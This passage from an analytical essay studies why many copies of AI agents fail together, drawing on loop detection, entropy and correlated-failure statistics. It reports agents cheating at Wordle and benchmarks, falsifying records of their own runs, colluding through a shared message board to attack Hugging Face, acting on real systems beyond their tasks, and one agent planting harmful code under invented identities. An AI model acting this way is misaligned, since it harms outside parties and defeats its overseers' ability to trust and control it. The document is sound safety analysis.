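A different team from the one behind the coding loops tested this in *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) by giving models false feedback on their programs. In their example, a model writes a correct program, but two of the four visible tests are wrong. The harness reports that the program failed one of the wrong tests. The model changes its program to pass that test, and the new version fails most of the 16 hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models sometimes abandoned correct programs in this way.

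In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games, in an environment where they could find the hidden answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 20 such runs each, often played several games before they first cheated. Once they had a successful cheat in memory, they almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setup.

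The study calls hacking "addictive", but remembering where the answer is would be enough to explain the pattern. A fairer test of self-reinforcement would compare agents that had used the trick with agents that had only read about it.

A behavior that is easy to enter and hard to leave becomes more common as runs get longer. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of discovering a cheat in each game and always keeps using it afterward. Then 65 percent of runs will be cheating after 10 games and more than 99 percent after 50. In short tests, some copies of the agent would cheat and others would not, but this difference would nearly disappear with longer use.

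According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), reward hacking can arise when a system revises its own persistent text, such as a prompt, to get a better score. The exploit would then carry over to every later run that loads the revised text.

### Stalling, escalation and what runs have in common

An agent that keeps repeating a search, or waits day after day for something to happen, mostly wastes money. Escalation is more dangerous because each action goes further than the last. Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats of "total nuclear legal intervention" reached nobody because the supplier was simulated. An agent with a working email account could have sent them to a real company, and one with access to payments could have disputed the charge.

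Escalation in the vending simulation began with a shared mistake, but the runs ended differently. Even among the five runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model contacted the FBI in one, blamed the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new one in another, and in the best run tracked its sales closely enough to notice that weekends were busier. This is path-dependent lock-in after a common trigger. If many copies of a model received the same ambiguous delivery emails, many would probably make the same first mistake and then go wrong in different ways.

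Repeated tool calls are also closer to lock-in, because each run gets stuck on whichever call it happened to make. The Wordle cheat is a better candidate for a common endpoint, since runs of three models arrived at the same kind of trick at different times and then kept using it. The transcendence talk is a weaker candidate because it comes from one pair of agents in one shop, though it resembles what related Claude models did in self-conversations.

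### Detecting a loop and getting out of it

The simplest detectors look for exact repeats. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. This rule misses an agent that alternates between two actions, which *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) lists as a separate defect. It would also miss Claude 3.5 Haiku's threats, because each email was different. A stricter rule would interrupt more runs that repeat themselves but would otherwise succeed.

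*TokenEconomizer* (2026) detects loops in two stages. A simple rule flags a possible loop, and a language model then judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The model receives counts of errors and edits and a digest of the last 24 actions. This could catch an agent that keeps failing in slightly different ways. But the digest leaves out the task and the contents of files, so the model could not detect a false note in memory.

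Blocking a repeated action doesn't necessarily stop the agent from trying it again. In the coding study, a blocker refused duplicate calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed duplicates in 71 percent of tasks, compared with 70 percent without the blocker. Adding a list of past actions to the summary did not help much either, and loop rates were still between 52 and 63 percent.

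Training worked better. Chen and colleagues paired each repeated action with the first different, non-looping action the agent took later in the same run, then trained the model to prefer the later one. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57 to 6 percent, but the share of tasks it solved barely rose, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The larger Qwen3-32B's share of tasks solved rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of the change is that the trained model answers sooner. At points where it had previously looped, the share of next actions that ended the task rose from 4 to 24 percent.

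Starting a fresh context helps when the old text is causing the problem. Gumaan cites a 2026 study by Yang that put the error rate about seven times higher when a failed attempt stayed in the context. But a reset doesn't help if the model would make the same choice again, or if a memory file brings the mistake back. With a memory file, the harness would also have to remove the notes or make the agent verify them. The coding study varied how memory stored the past but not whether it was true, so its loop rates can't show how long a false note persists.

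An external check can break a loop that would survive a reset, provided the check does not share the error. In the second phase of its shop experiment, Anthropic had Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers, and this was among the most effective changes. Cash, the AI chief executive, was a poorer check. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Cash was introduced, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this partly to Cash and Claudius being the same underlying model, with many of the same blind spots.

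Even an independent check can be wrong, as were the tests that led models to abandon correct programs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends keeping evidence of task quality separate from the score and deciding in advance what happens when the two disagree. For the agent with the missing cans, a suitable rule would be that a new stock count overrides the notes.

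## How likely every copy is to fail in the same way

An agent with a false note in its memory may correct the mistake within a turn or never notice it. How quickly runs recover affects how many copies of a model are failing at any moment, but not whether they start failing together.

### Entering and leaving a harmful state

Suppose that at each turn, a run that is behaving normally has a chance h of entering a harmful state, and a run already in that state has a chance r of leaving it. If the probability of being in the state is now p, then one turn later it is

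p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h

For a run that starts out normal, the probability after T turns is therefore

h/(h + r) × [1 − (1 − h − r)^T]

This rises towards h/(h + r), the level at which as many runs leave the state as enter it. The table uses an assumed h of 1 percent.

| Chance of leaving per turn | In the state at turn 10 | At turn 50 | At turn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 8% | 16% | 17% |
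| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If runs can't leave the state, 99 percent of them are in it by turn 500, so nearly every copy can fail even if the copies run independently. A 5 percent chance of leaving keeps the share in the state below 17 percent, however long the runs last.

By turn 50, however, 39 percent of runs have entered the state at least once, regardless of how likely they are to leave it. That figure is more relevant to harm that takes only one turn, such as sending a payment, and the share of runs currently in the state to harm that builds up, such as encouraging a user's delusion.

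Simhi and colleagues used the same two-state model for conversations. Their results imply that a model giving false answers or being sycophantic has a 26 to 75 percent chance of stopping at each turn, which would make both states very weak traps. But these faults are common, with an 11 to 62 percent chance of entering them, and a rare harmful state could be much harder to leave.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant, but a self-reinforcing loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. If r starts at 5 percent and only falls, the share at turn 50 is between 16 and 39 percent.

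### One average, three outcomes

Now suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and on average 1 percent of them fail. That average is compatible with very different outcomes.

| Source of the failures | Copies that fail | Result of rerunning a failed copy on the same context |
|---|---|---|
| Every context carries a 1% chance of failure | About 100 | Almost always succeeds |
| One context in 100 makes failure certain, and all copies share the same context | None (99% of the time) or all 10,000 (1%) | Fails again |
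| One context in 100 makes failure certain, and each copy draws its own context | About 100 | Fails again |

A company can't tell from the number of failures whether they come from chance in every run or from bad contexts that only some copies received. It can find out by rerunning the failed copies with the same contexts, but that won't show whether the next bad context will reach one copy or all of them. That depends on how the company uses the model, so nobody can learn it from the weights alone.

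Low output entropy makes a failure more repeatable. Suppose a model chooses between a harmful and a safe answer, each a single token. Lowering the temperature pushes the chance of harm in each context towards 0 or 100 percent.

| Chance of harm at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |

At low temperature, a model's output depends almost entirely on its context, with little variation from sampling. Reducing the temperature can raise or lower the average failure rate, depending on how many contexts started with a failure probability above 50 percent. It correlates failures across copies only if those copies share contexts.

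Copies can share a system prompt, a software update or a web page that many agents read at about the same time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single prompt or unusual case could cause every agent built on the same model to fail. Their agreement could then make the wrong answer look reliable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes this common exposure from contagion, in which trouble in one agent spreads to others. Through contagion, copies that started with separate contexts can come to share context.

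### A small correlation among many copies

The correlation between two copies' outcomes, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the copies always fail or succeed together. With N copies and an average failure rate p, each copy adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds another ρp(1 − p). The total variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

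The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 10,000 copies and a 1 percent failure rate, the average number of failures is 100 whether or not the failures are correlated, but the standard deviation can be much larger when they are.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 315 |
| 1 | 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two copies, but among 10,000 it makes the swings in the number of failures ten times larger than if the copies failed independently. The share of copies that fail still swings by about one percentage point, however many copies are added.

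*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) calls this kind of limit an aggregation floor. When misleading information circulated in its simulated financial markets, errors were five to seven times as large as those from random noise alone, because the agents failed at the same time.

The formula gives the size of the swings, but not the chance that every copy fails at once. A correlation of 0.01 could arise because the failure rate drifts from day to day. In a standard model of such drift, more than 300 of the 10,000 copies would fail on about one day in 20, but all of them would practically never fail together. The same correlation could arise if about 100 copies fail independently on an ordinary day, and each day there is a one in 10,000 chance that a shared trigger makes every copy fail.

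If copies either share a context or draw their contexts independently, the correlation between two copies' failures is the chance that they share a context multiplied by the correlation between two runs on the same context. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimated the second quantity in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They had AI models answer each research question up to 64 times and calculated how much of the variation in success came from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs on the same question.

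The question's share of the variance, which is also the correlation between two runs on the same question, ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. It was lowest for GPT-4o on the hardest set of questions, which it answered correctly 6.6 percent of the time, and highest for GPT-5 on the easiest set. If the correlation between copies on the same task were 0.7, the overall correlation would reach 0.01 with only one pair of copies in 70 sharing a task.

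These figures are for correct answers, and the correlation for a rare harm could be quite different. They also depend on the mix of questions. If every question were equally hard for the model, the correlation would be zero, because knowing that one run had failed wouldn't help predict whether the next would.

### What an attractor adds

So far, we have treated two contexts as either shared or separate. An attractor makes that distinction less clear, because runs from different starting points end up behaving the same way.

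Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent are answering different customers, and all of them receive the same notice about a price change. Without an attractor, the notice might derail only the 500 copies whose other messages happen to make it confusing. If the notice instead pushes runs into an attractor's wide basin, 9,500 copies might end up in the harmful state, because the differences between their other messages would matter much less.

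A wide basin can also make nearly every copy fail without a shared trigger. If the basin covers 95 percent of the contexts the copies encounter, about 9,500 of 10,000 copies will fail each time, even if their contexts are independent. The correlation would be zero, because one copy's failure wouldn't change the chance that another fails. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only if the average failure rate is also low.

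Evidence on the width of real basins is limited. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models still ended in separate regions when both speakers had a neutral role instead of a side to defend, but those regions mostly reflect style. Even the spiritual bliss state was much less common when Claude Opus 4 had an assigned task.

Path-dependent lock-in lacks this effect, since different copies can get stuck in different states.

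### Would tests find it before release?

A developer would notice a universal attractor before releasing the model if its basin were wide and runs reached it quickly. If half of all runs ended in a harmful state, ten independent tests would miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time.

Rarer failures are much easier to miss. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For 200 runs, this chance is above 5 percent whenever p is below about 1.5 percent. A model that passes all 200 tests could therefore still fail in about 150 of 10,000 copies. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

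The tests also have to be long enough, because short ones can miss an attractor that most long runs would eventually enter. Suppose a run has a one in 10,000 chance per turn of entering a state that it can't leave. If 200 tests run for 20 turns each, or 4,000 turns altogether, there is a 67 percent chance that none of them enters the state. But an agent left running for 10,000 turns would have a 63 percent chance of ending up in it.

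Repeating a prompt adds less information than running a new one. If the 200 runs consist of 20 attempts at each of 10 prompts, and runs on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.7, they provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. The limit then rises from 1.5 percent to roughly 19 percent.

These calculations all assume that testing resembles use. That assumption failed in *Conditional misalignment*, where standard tests almost never revealed the models' harmful persona. More tests of the same kind would not reveal a shared trigger that appears only after testing, such as one that comes from a later news event or a new tool's error message.

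Statistical forecasts help estimate how risk grows with use, but they don't help with this problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the riskiest queries in an evaluation to predict how risk grows with the number of queries, for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. It does not study user queries that differ in kind from those in the evaluation, and it suggests building evaluations from past usage or small trial releases.

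*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer to each query, then uses those estimates to predict how bad the worst of a number of new queries will be. Estimates from 30 percent of 7,725 harmful queries gave reliable predictions for the other 70 percent. But these were 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, split at random, so most of the new queries probably had paraphrases among the 30 percent. The result is good evidence that the method works when test queries resemble those in actual use, but it doesn't show how well the method works when they differ.

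### Are errors systematic or random?

If copies mostly make random errors, they will tend to fail in different ways even on the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models the same tasks, usually at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety.

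Each model's error is the sum of two parts. The squared bias measures how far the average outcome is from the correct one, and the variance measures how much individual outcomes scatter around that average. If a program passes a test in 70 percent of runs, its error is 0.30, of which 0.09 is squared bias and 0.21, or 70 percent of the error, is variance.

Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the same question, longer answers also varied more than shorter ones but were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

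This is mildly reassuring for groups of copies, because random errors partly cancel out. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. A vote among copies can therefore remove much of the random error, but not the errors they share.

We can learn little about rare failures from this measure, though. For any pass-or-fail outcome, the share of error that counts as variance within a context equals the success rate in that context. So 99 percent of the error counts as variance when every context has a 1 percent chance of failure, but none of it does when failure is certain in one context in 100 and never happens in the others. The measure can separate chance failures from failures that depend on the context, but it can't show whether many copies will meet the bad context together.

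A run can get stuck even if other copies fail in different ways. The vending machine runs broke down differently, and some then stayed stuck. Hägele and colleagues saw a hint of something similar when they trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curved surface. The variance share rose with each step but leveled off earlier in smaller models, which lost the correct path and stagnated.

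They also caution that their tasks had clear correct answers. If developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, they expect bias to dominate as the model becomes more capable. Every copy has the same training, so this bias could plausibly lead all of them into the same harmful state.

### Similar answers to the same prompt

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model at temperature 1. They measured the similarity of responses by comparing their embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

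Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so their embeddings will be close even if their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study compares the models with people answering the same requests.

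The best-known example was the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of responses, and the rest were spread over dozens of alternatives. Responses about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics they tried.

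This correction matters for copies of a model. If the most common answer to a request were harmful, most of the copies that received the request would give it. But because the model can also give other answers, its behavior is easier to change without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably made responses more varied.

Both studies compare responses to the same request, so they support the idea that copies in a shared context behave alike, but they don't show that copies in different contexts do. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, so shared training did not make the answers to unrelated requests similar. However, these were single responses, and an attractor might appear only after many turns.

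A company could use several models to depend less on one set of weights, but this protects it less than it appears to. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability less than half as much as if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered more than the prompts.

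### What reinforcement learning does to entropy

Reinforcement learning makes a model produce successful answers more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, until it had largely stopped exploring. This self-reinforcing loop changes the weights, so it affects every copy of the model, unlike a loop in one run's context.

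*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* explains how a modest preference can become a near-certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60 percent of the time, and the earlier model was equally likely to give either. The odds of A after training are then

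(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.1, this comes to about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A 98 percent of the time. The calculation is the same as for lowering the sampling temperature to 0.1, except that training has built the result into the weights. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a geometry problem for which people prefer one method 60 percent of the time, but only the other method works. A model that reproduced the human mix would succeed in 40 percent of attempts, whereas the trained model and its copies would fail almost every time.

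The loss of entropy can be useful. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports a formula from Cui and colleagues in which performance during training rises as entropy falls:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the training run. Under this formula, R can't rise above b − a, the value it reaches when entropy is zero. Low entropy makes both good and bad behavior more consistent, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that safety training also aims for uniform outputs, because a model should refuse a dangerous request every time.

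The loss of entropy is also uneven and partly avoidable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts like those used in training than on other prompts, so a model's behavior may be more predictable on familiar tasks. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why some common training methods reduce entropy and others preserve it, and proposes ways to control it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too much and too little variety.

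Less varied answers also don't necessarily mean fewer endpoints. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mohammadi that found reinforcement learning from human feedback drove models "toward fewer attractor states". *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which diversity fell most steeply during a common form of preference training. But OLMo's conversations with itself became much more varied after its preference training. A model can apparently give more uniform answers to single questions and still have more varied long conversations. Falling entropy in training is good evidence that copies will behave alike on the same input, but only weak evidence that long runs will reach a common endpoint.

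### Temperature and repeatable harm

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how temperature affects the repeatability of harmful answers. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters received 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

Temperature seems to affect which attempts fail more than how many fail. On average, 7.8 percent of requests received different labels across the five attempts at temperature 0, compared with 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3 percent, though Larsen suspects that some of those responses were too incoherent to help. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found no significant difference in overall refusals between temperatures 0 and 0.7 in six models.

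Even at temperature 1, about 81 percent of requests received the same label all five times, so the request usually mattered more than the random draw. But five attempts can miss a rare exception. A request with a 5 percent chance of a different label on each attempt would still receive the same label all five times in 77 percent of cases.

Most of the unstable requests were ones where it is unclear what behavior is acceptable. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 percent of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

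Copies also did not always produce identical text at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five attempts for 73 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 percent. Small rounding differences in the hardware probably caused the variation. The judge occasionally gave different labels to identical text, which accounts for some of the apparent changes, so the exact rates are uncertain. Larger models may behave differently.

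Larsen measured single responses to direct requests, not whether long runs enter a harmful state and stay there. A similar test for attractors would start many runs from each of a varied set of contexts at several temperatures, then record how often each context led to the harmful state and how long the runs stayed in it.

When a single request reaches every copy, raising the temperature can help or hurt, depending on how likely compliance is. If the chance of compliance at temperature 1 is 60 percent, moving from temperature 0 to 1 reduces the number of copies that comply from nearly all 10,000 to about 6,000. If the chance is 5 percent, the same change raises the number from almost none to about 500.

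## What groups of copies have done in tests and incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of computer security tests, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A harmful attractor shared by every copy could produce this pattern, but so could a single event that triggered all the attacks, or agents influencing one another. The agents' similar behavior is strong evidence of a common tendency if they arrived at it separately, but much weaker evidence if they were talking to each other.

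These agents were talking to each other. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought.

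### From impossible tasks to a message board

The tests came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they shared a store of software packages, where each could see traces of what the others had fetched.

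On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave short messages in this store, and asked for help. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the discussion was about cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so none of them could submit a flag just to test this. The belief lasted for days, and new agents picked it up from the board. One agent passed its research to a newcomer that had the same task and more time left, and warned it that the scorer was strict.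 A false note in a memory file can mislead one agent in the same way, but here hundreds of agents were reading the notes.

The attack grew out of the agents' search for a way around this imaginary check. They were looking for records on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent confirmed that it worked and posted the result, and hundreds of agents stopped their own work to join in. Hugging Face locked out the last of them on July 13.

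### The agents that took no part

| Group | Number of agents | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on the tests | Tens of thousands | Little, unless they used the board |
| Used the message board | About 1,200 | Most of their messages concerned ways to cheat |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% joined the attack |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 | About 95% ran on one internal OpenAI model |

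If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent of the agents used the board and no more than 3.5 percent joined the attack. If impossible tasks were spread evenly, at least 6,000 agents had one, five times as many as used the board, so having an impossible task was not enough to produce either behavior. The rest of those agents may have given up, cheated alone or run out of time before they noticed the messages. Wijk and colleagues analyzed only agents that had used the board, so they can't say which.

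About 500 agents used the board but never attacked Hugging Face. At most 53 of them had been on the board for four hours or more when the attack began. Many of the rest had probably finished their runs by then. At least one agent looked at what the others were doing, judged it malicious and decided to take no part.

The agents that joined generally recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They reasoned that the findings would be useful to the whole group and seemed inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions.

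OpenAI says that one internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly drove the incident. Nearly all the other attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that the internal model was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched.

### One discovery, hundreds of participants

Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent once the second agent confirmed the way in. The agents had many different tasks, so the timing is hard to explain without the message they had all read. The message acted as a shared trigger that came from a fellow agent rather than from outside the group.

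The 700 participants therefore can't count as 700 independent results. By the formula for correlated failures, if the correlation between any two agents' decisions to join were 0.5, 700 agents would provide about as much information as two independent ones. The real correlation is unknown because estimating it would require many separate groups of agents, and there was only one.

Communication also makes rare successes matter more. Suppose 500 isolated agents each have a 0.5 percent chance of finding a way into some system. On average, two or three will succeed, and there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. If the agents share what they find, one success is enough for all 500 to get in. A message board that spreads whichever trick worked therefore amplifies rare results, whereas averaging the answers of several copies removes some of their random errors. A developer that tested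 the agents one at a time would see break-ins in 0.5 percent of tests and could easily conclude that the problem was small.

The agents divided the attack into jobs, and a few of them assigned work to the rest. One coordinator, the newcomer that had inherited the earlier research, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the time it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that traced back to that coordinator.

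Some agents wrecked their own runs in experiments that could help only the other agents. One agent was the first to propose a kind of experiment that would report on the scorer after a run had ended. It set one up in its own run but removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its score seemed too high. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs, and about 7 percent managed to falsify a small part of them. A monitor that looks for many copies doing the same thing could miss a group like this, because agents working on one plan may each do something different.

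These percentages are less certain than the number of participants. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The number of participants was easier to check, because the investigators could pick 100 messages at random and look for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that their transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

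### Behavior that agents invented separately

Some of the agents' behavior arose more than once. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report dates the first such communication between agents to May. On July 6, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the package store, which erased the messages there. The tests restarted on the evening of July 7. By 17:00 UTC the next day, new agents had set up another board. The agent that founded the main board later that evening did not know this one existed.

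Agents adopted a smaller invention partly through separate discovery and partly through imitation. On July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board because the main list of messages had become too long. Nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent created a mailbox for the same reason, apparently without having seen the first. Other agents then took up the idea, and the chain of thought of one shows it deciding to copy the convention. By July 13, the agents had posted more than 19,000 messages in mailboxes. That total doesn't show how many agents thought of the idea themselves. The investigators could distinguish discovery from imitation only because they had the agents' reasoning and approximate times for their actions.

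The habit of building message boards arguably passes the arrival test, because agents with different tasks developed it in different weeks, and on two occasions within a few hours of each other. Training may partly explain the habit, since OpenAI's models had also used such boards during training. If training rewarded agents that got help this way, the habit would now be in the weights that every copy shares. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose.

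In the case of the erased messages, OpenAI started new runs, which reached the same behavior on their own. This is more evidence that runs arrive at the behavior, but it doesn't test whether a settled run returns to it after being disturbed.

The attack on Hugging Face is a much weaker example of an attractor. It happened once and depended on one agent finding exposed credentials. Before that, the agents had spent more than a day on other plans, such as swapping their target programs for easier versions. It is also unclear how long they would have kept attacking. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the runs shut them down. The coordinator that had inherited the early research seems to have given up by then, because the search it had ordered found nothing useful.

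This fits path-dependent lock-in better. Copies in this setting tended to work together to cheat, and an early accident determined where their efforts went. If OpenAI reran the tests under the same conditions, the agents would probably build another message board, but they might attack a different company or none at all.

### Four Claude agents that worked alone

By contrast, Anthropic reports four incidents in which the agents had no contact with one another. In each, a Claude model acted against real systems during a security test. The same outside partner built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes each case as involving one agent working alone for between 10 and 34 hours. None of the prompts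 specified which systems were off limits.

In this case, separate runs did behave similarly, but the faulty setup gave them a shared trigger. The false statement about the internet also makes their behavior weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules, because an agent without that tendency may attack a real company if it believes every system it can reach is part of an exercise.

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs for such cases and missed one of the four. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known cases and no others as serious, which is fair evidence that such incidents were rare across Anthropic's transcripts as a whole. But the chance that another copy would have done the same in the faulty setup depends on how many runs had that setup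 and how many of those stayed within bounds. Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give that chance, because most of the transcripts never had the faulty setup.

### The UK's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published such figures for an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

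In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 in nine runs and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, the true rate for Claude Mythos 5 in this setting could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 percent, but they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, and the rate for agents that find nothing left by earlier ones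 could be lower than 21 percent. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's long effort.

An error in the prompt, shared by a number of runs, also contributed by leading the agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. As with ExploitGym, a seemingly impossible task may have pushed the agents to look for other routes. AISI says this can't be the full explanation, since some agents that had everything they needed behaved the same way. No one had told the agents how they could use the internet either, though OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

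In the most serious run, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The challenge was a kind of disturbance, and the agent carried on with its plan, which is the pattern the return test is meant to detect. But this is one event in one run, and it has an ordinary explanation. The prompt told the agent to solve the challenge, and an agent that keeps pursuing an assigned goal will come back to it after a setback. If this persistence sustains the behavior, changing or withdrawing the goal might be enough to end it. AISI did not report testing this.

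AISI found no such actions in the other 34 runs of Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights, the same open internet access and much the same task. Milder rule-breaking is far more common, and AISI wrote in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Copies may share a broad readiness to cheat while only some of them, in some runs, go as far as deceiving real people.

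### Repeated trials in a simulation

In September, AISI moved this kind of test into a full simulation, where no agent could reach a real person and researchers could start every run from scratch. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, presumably including GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

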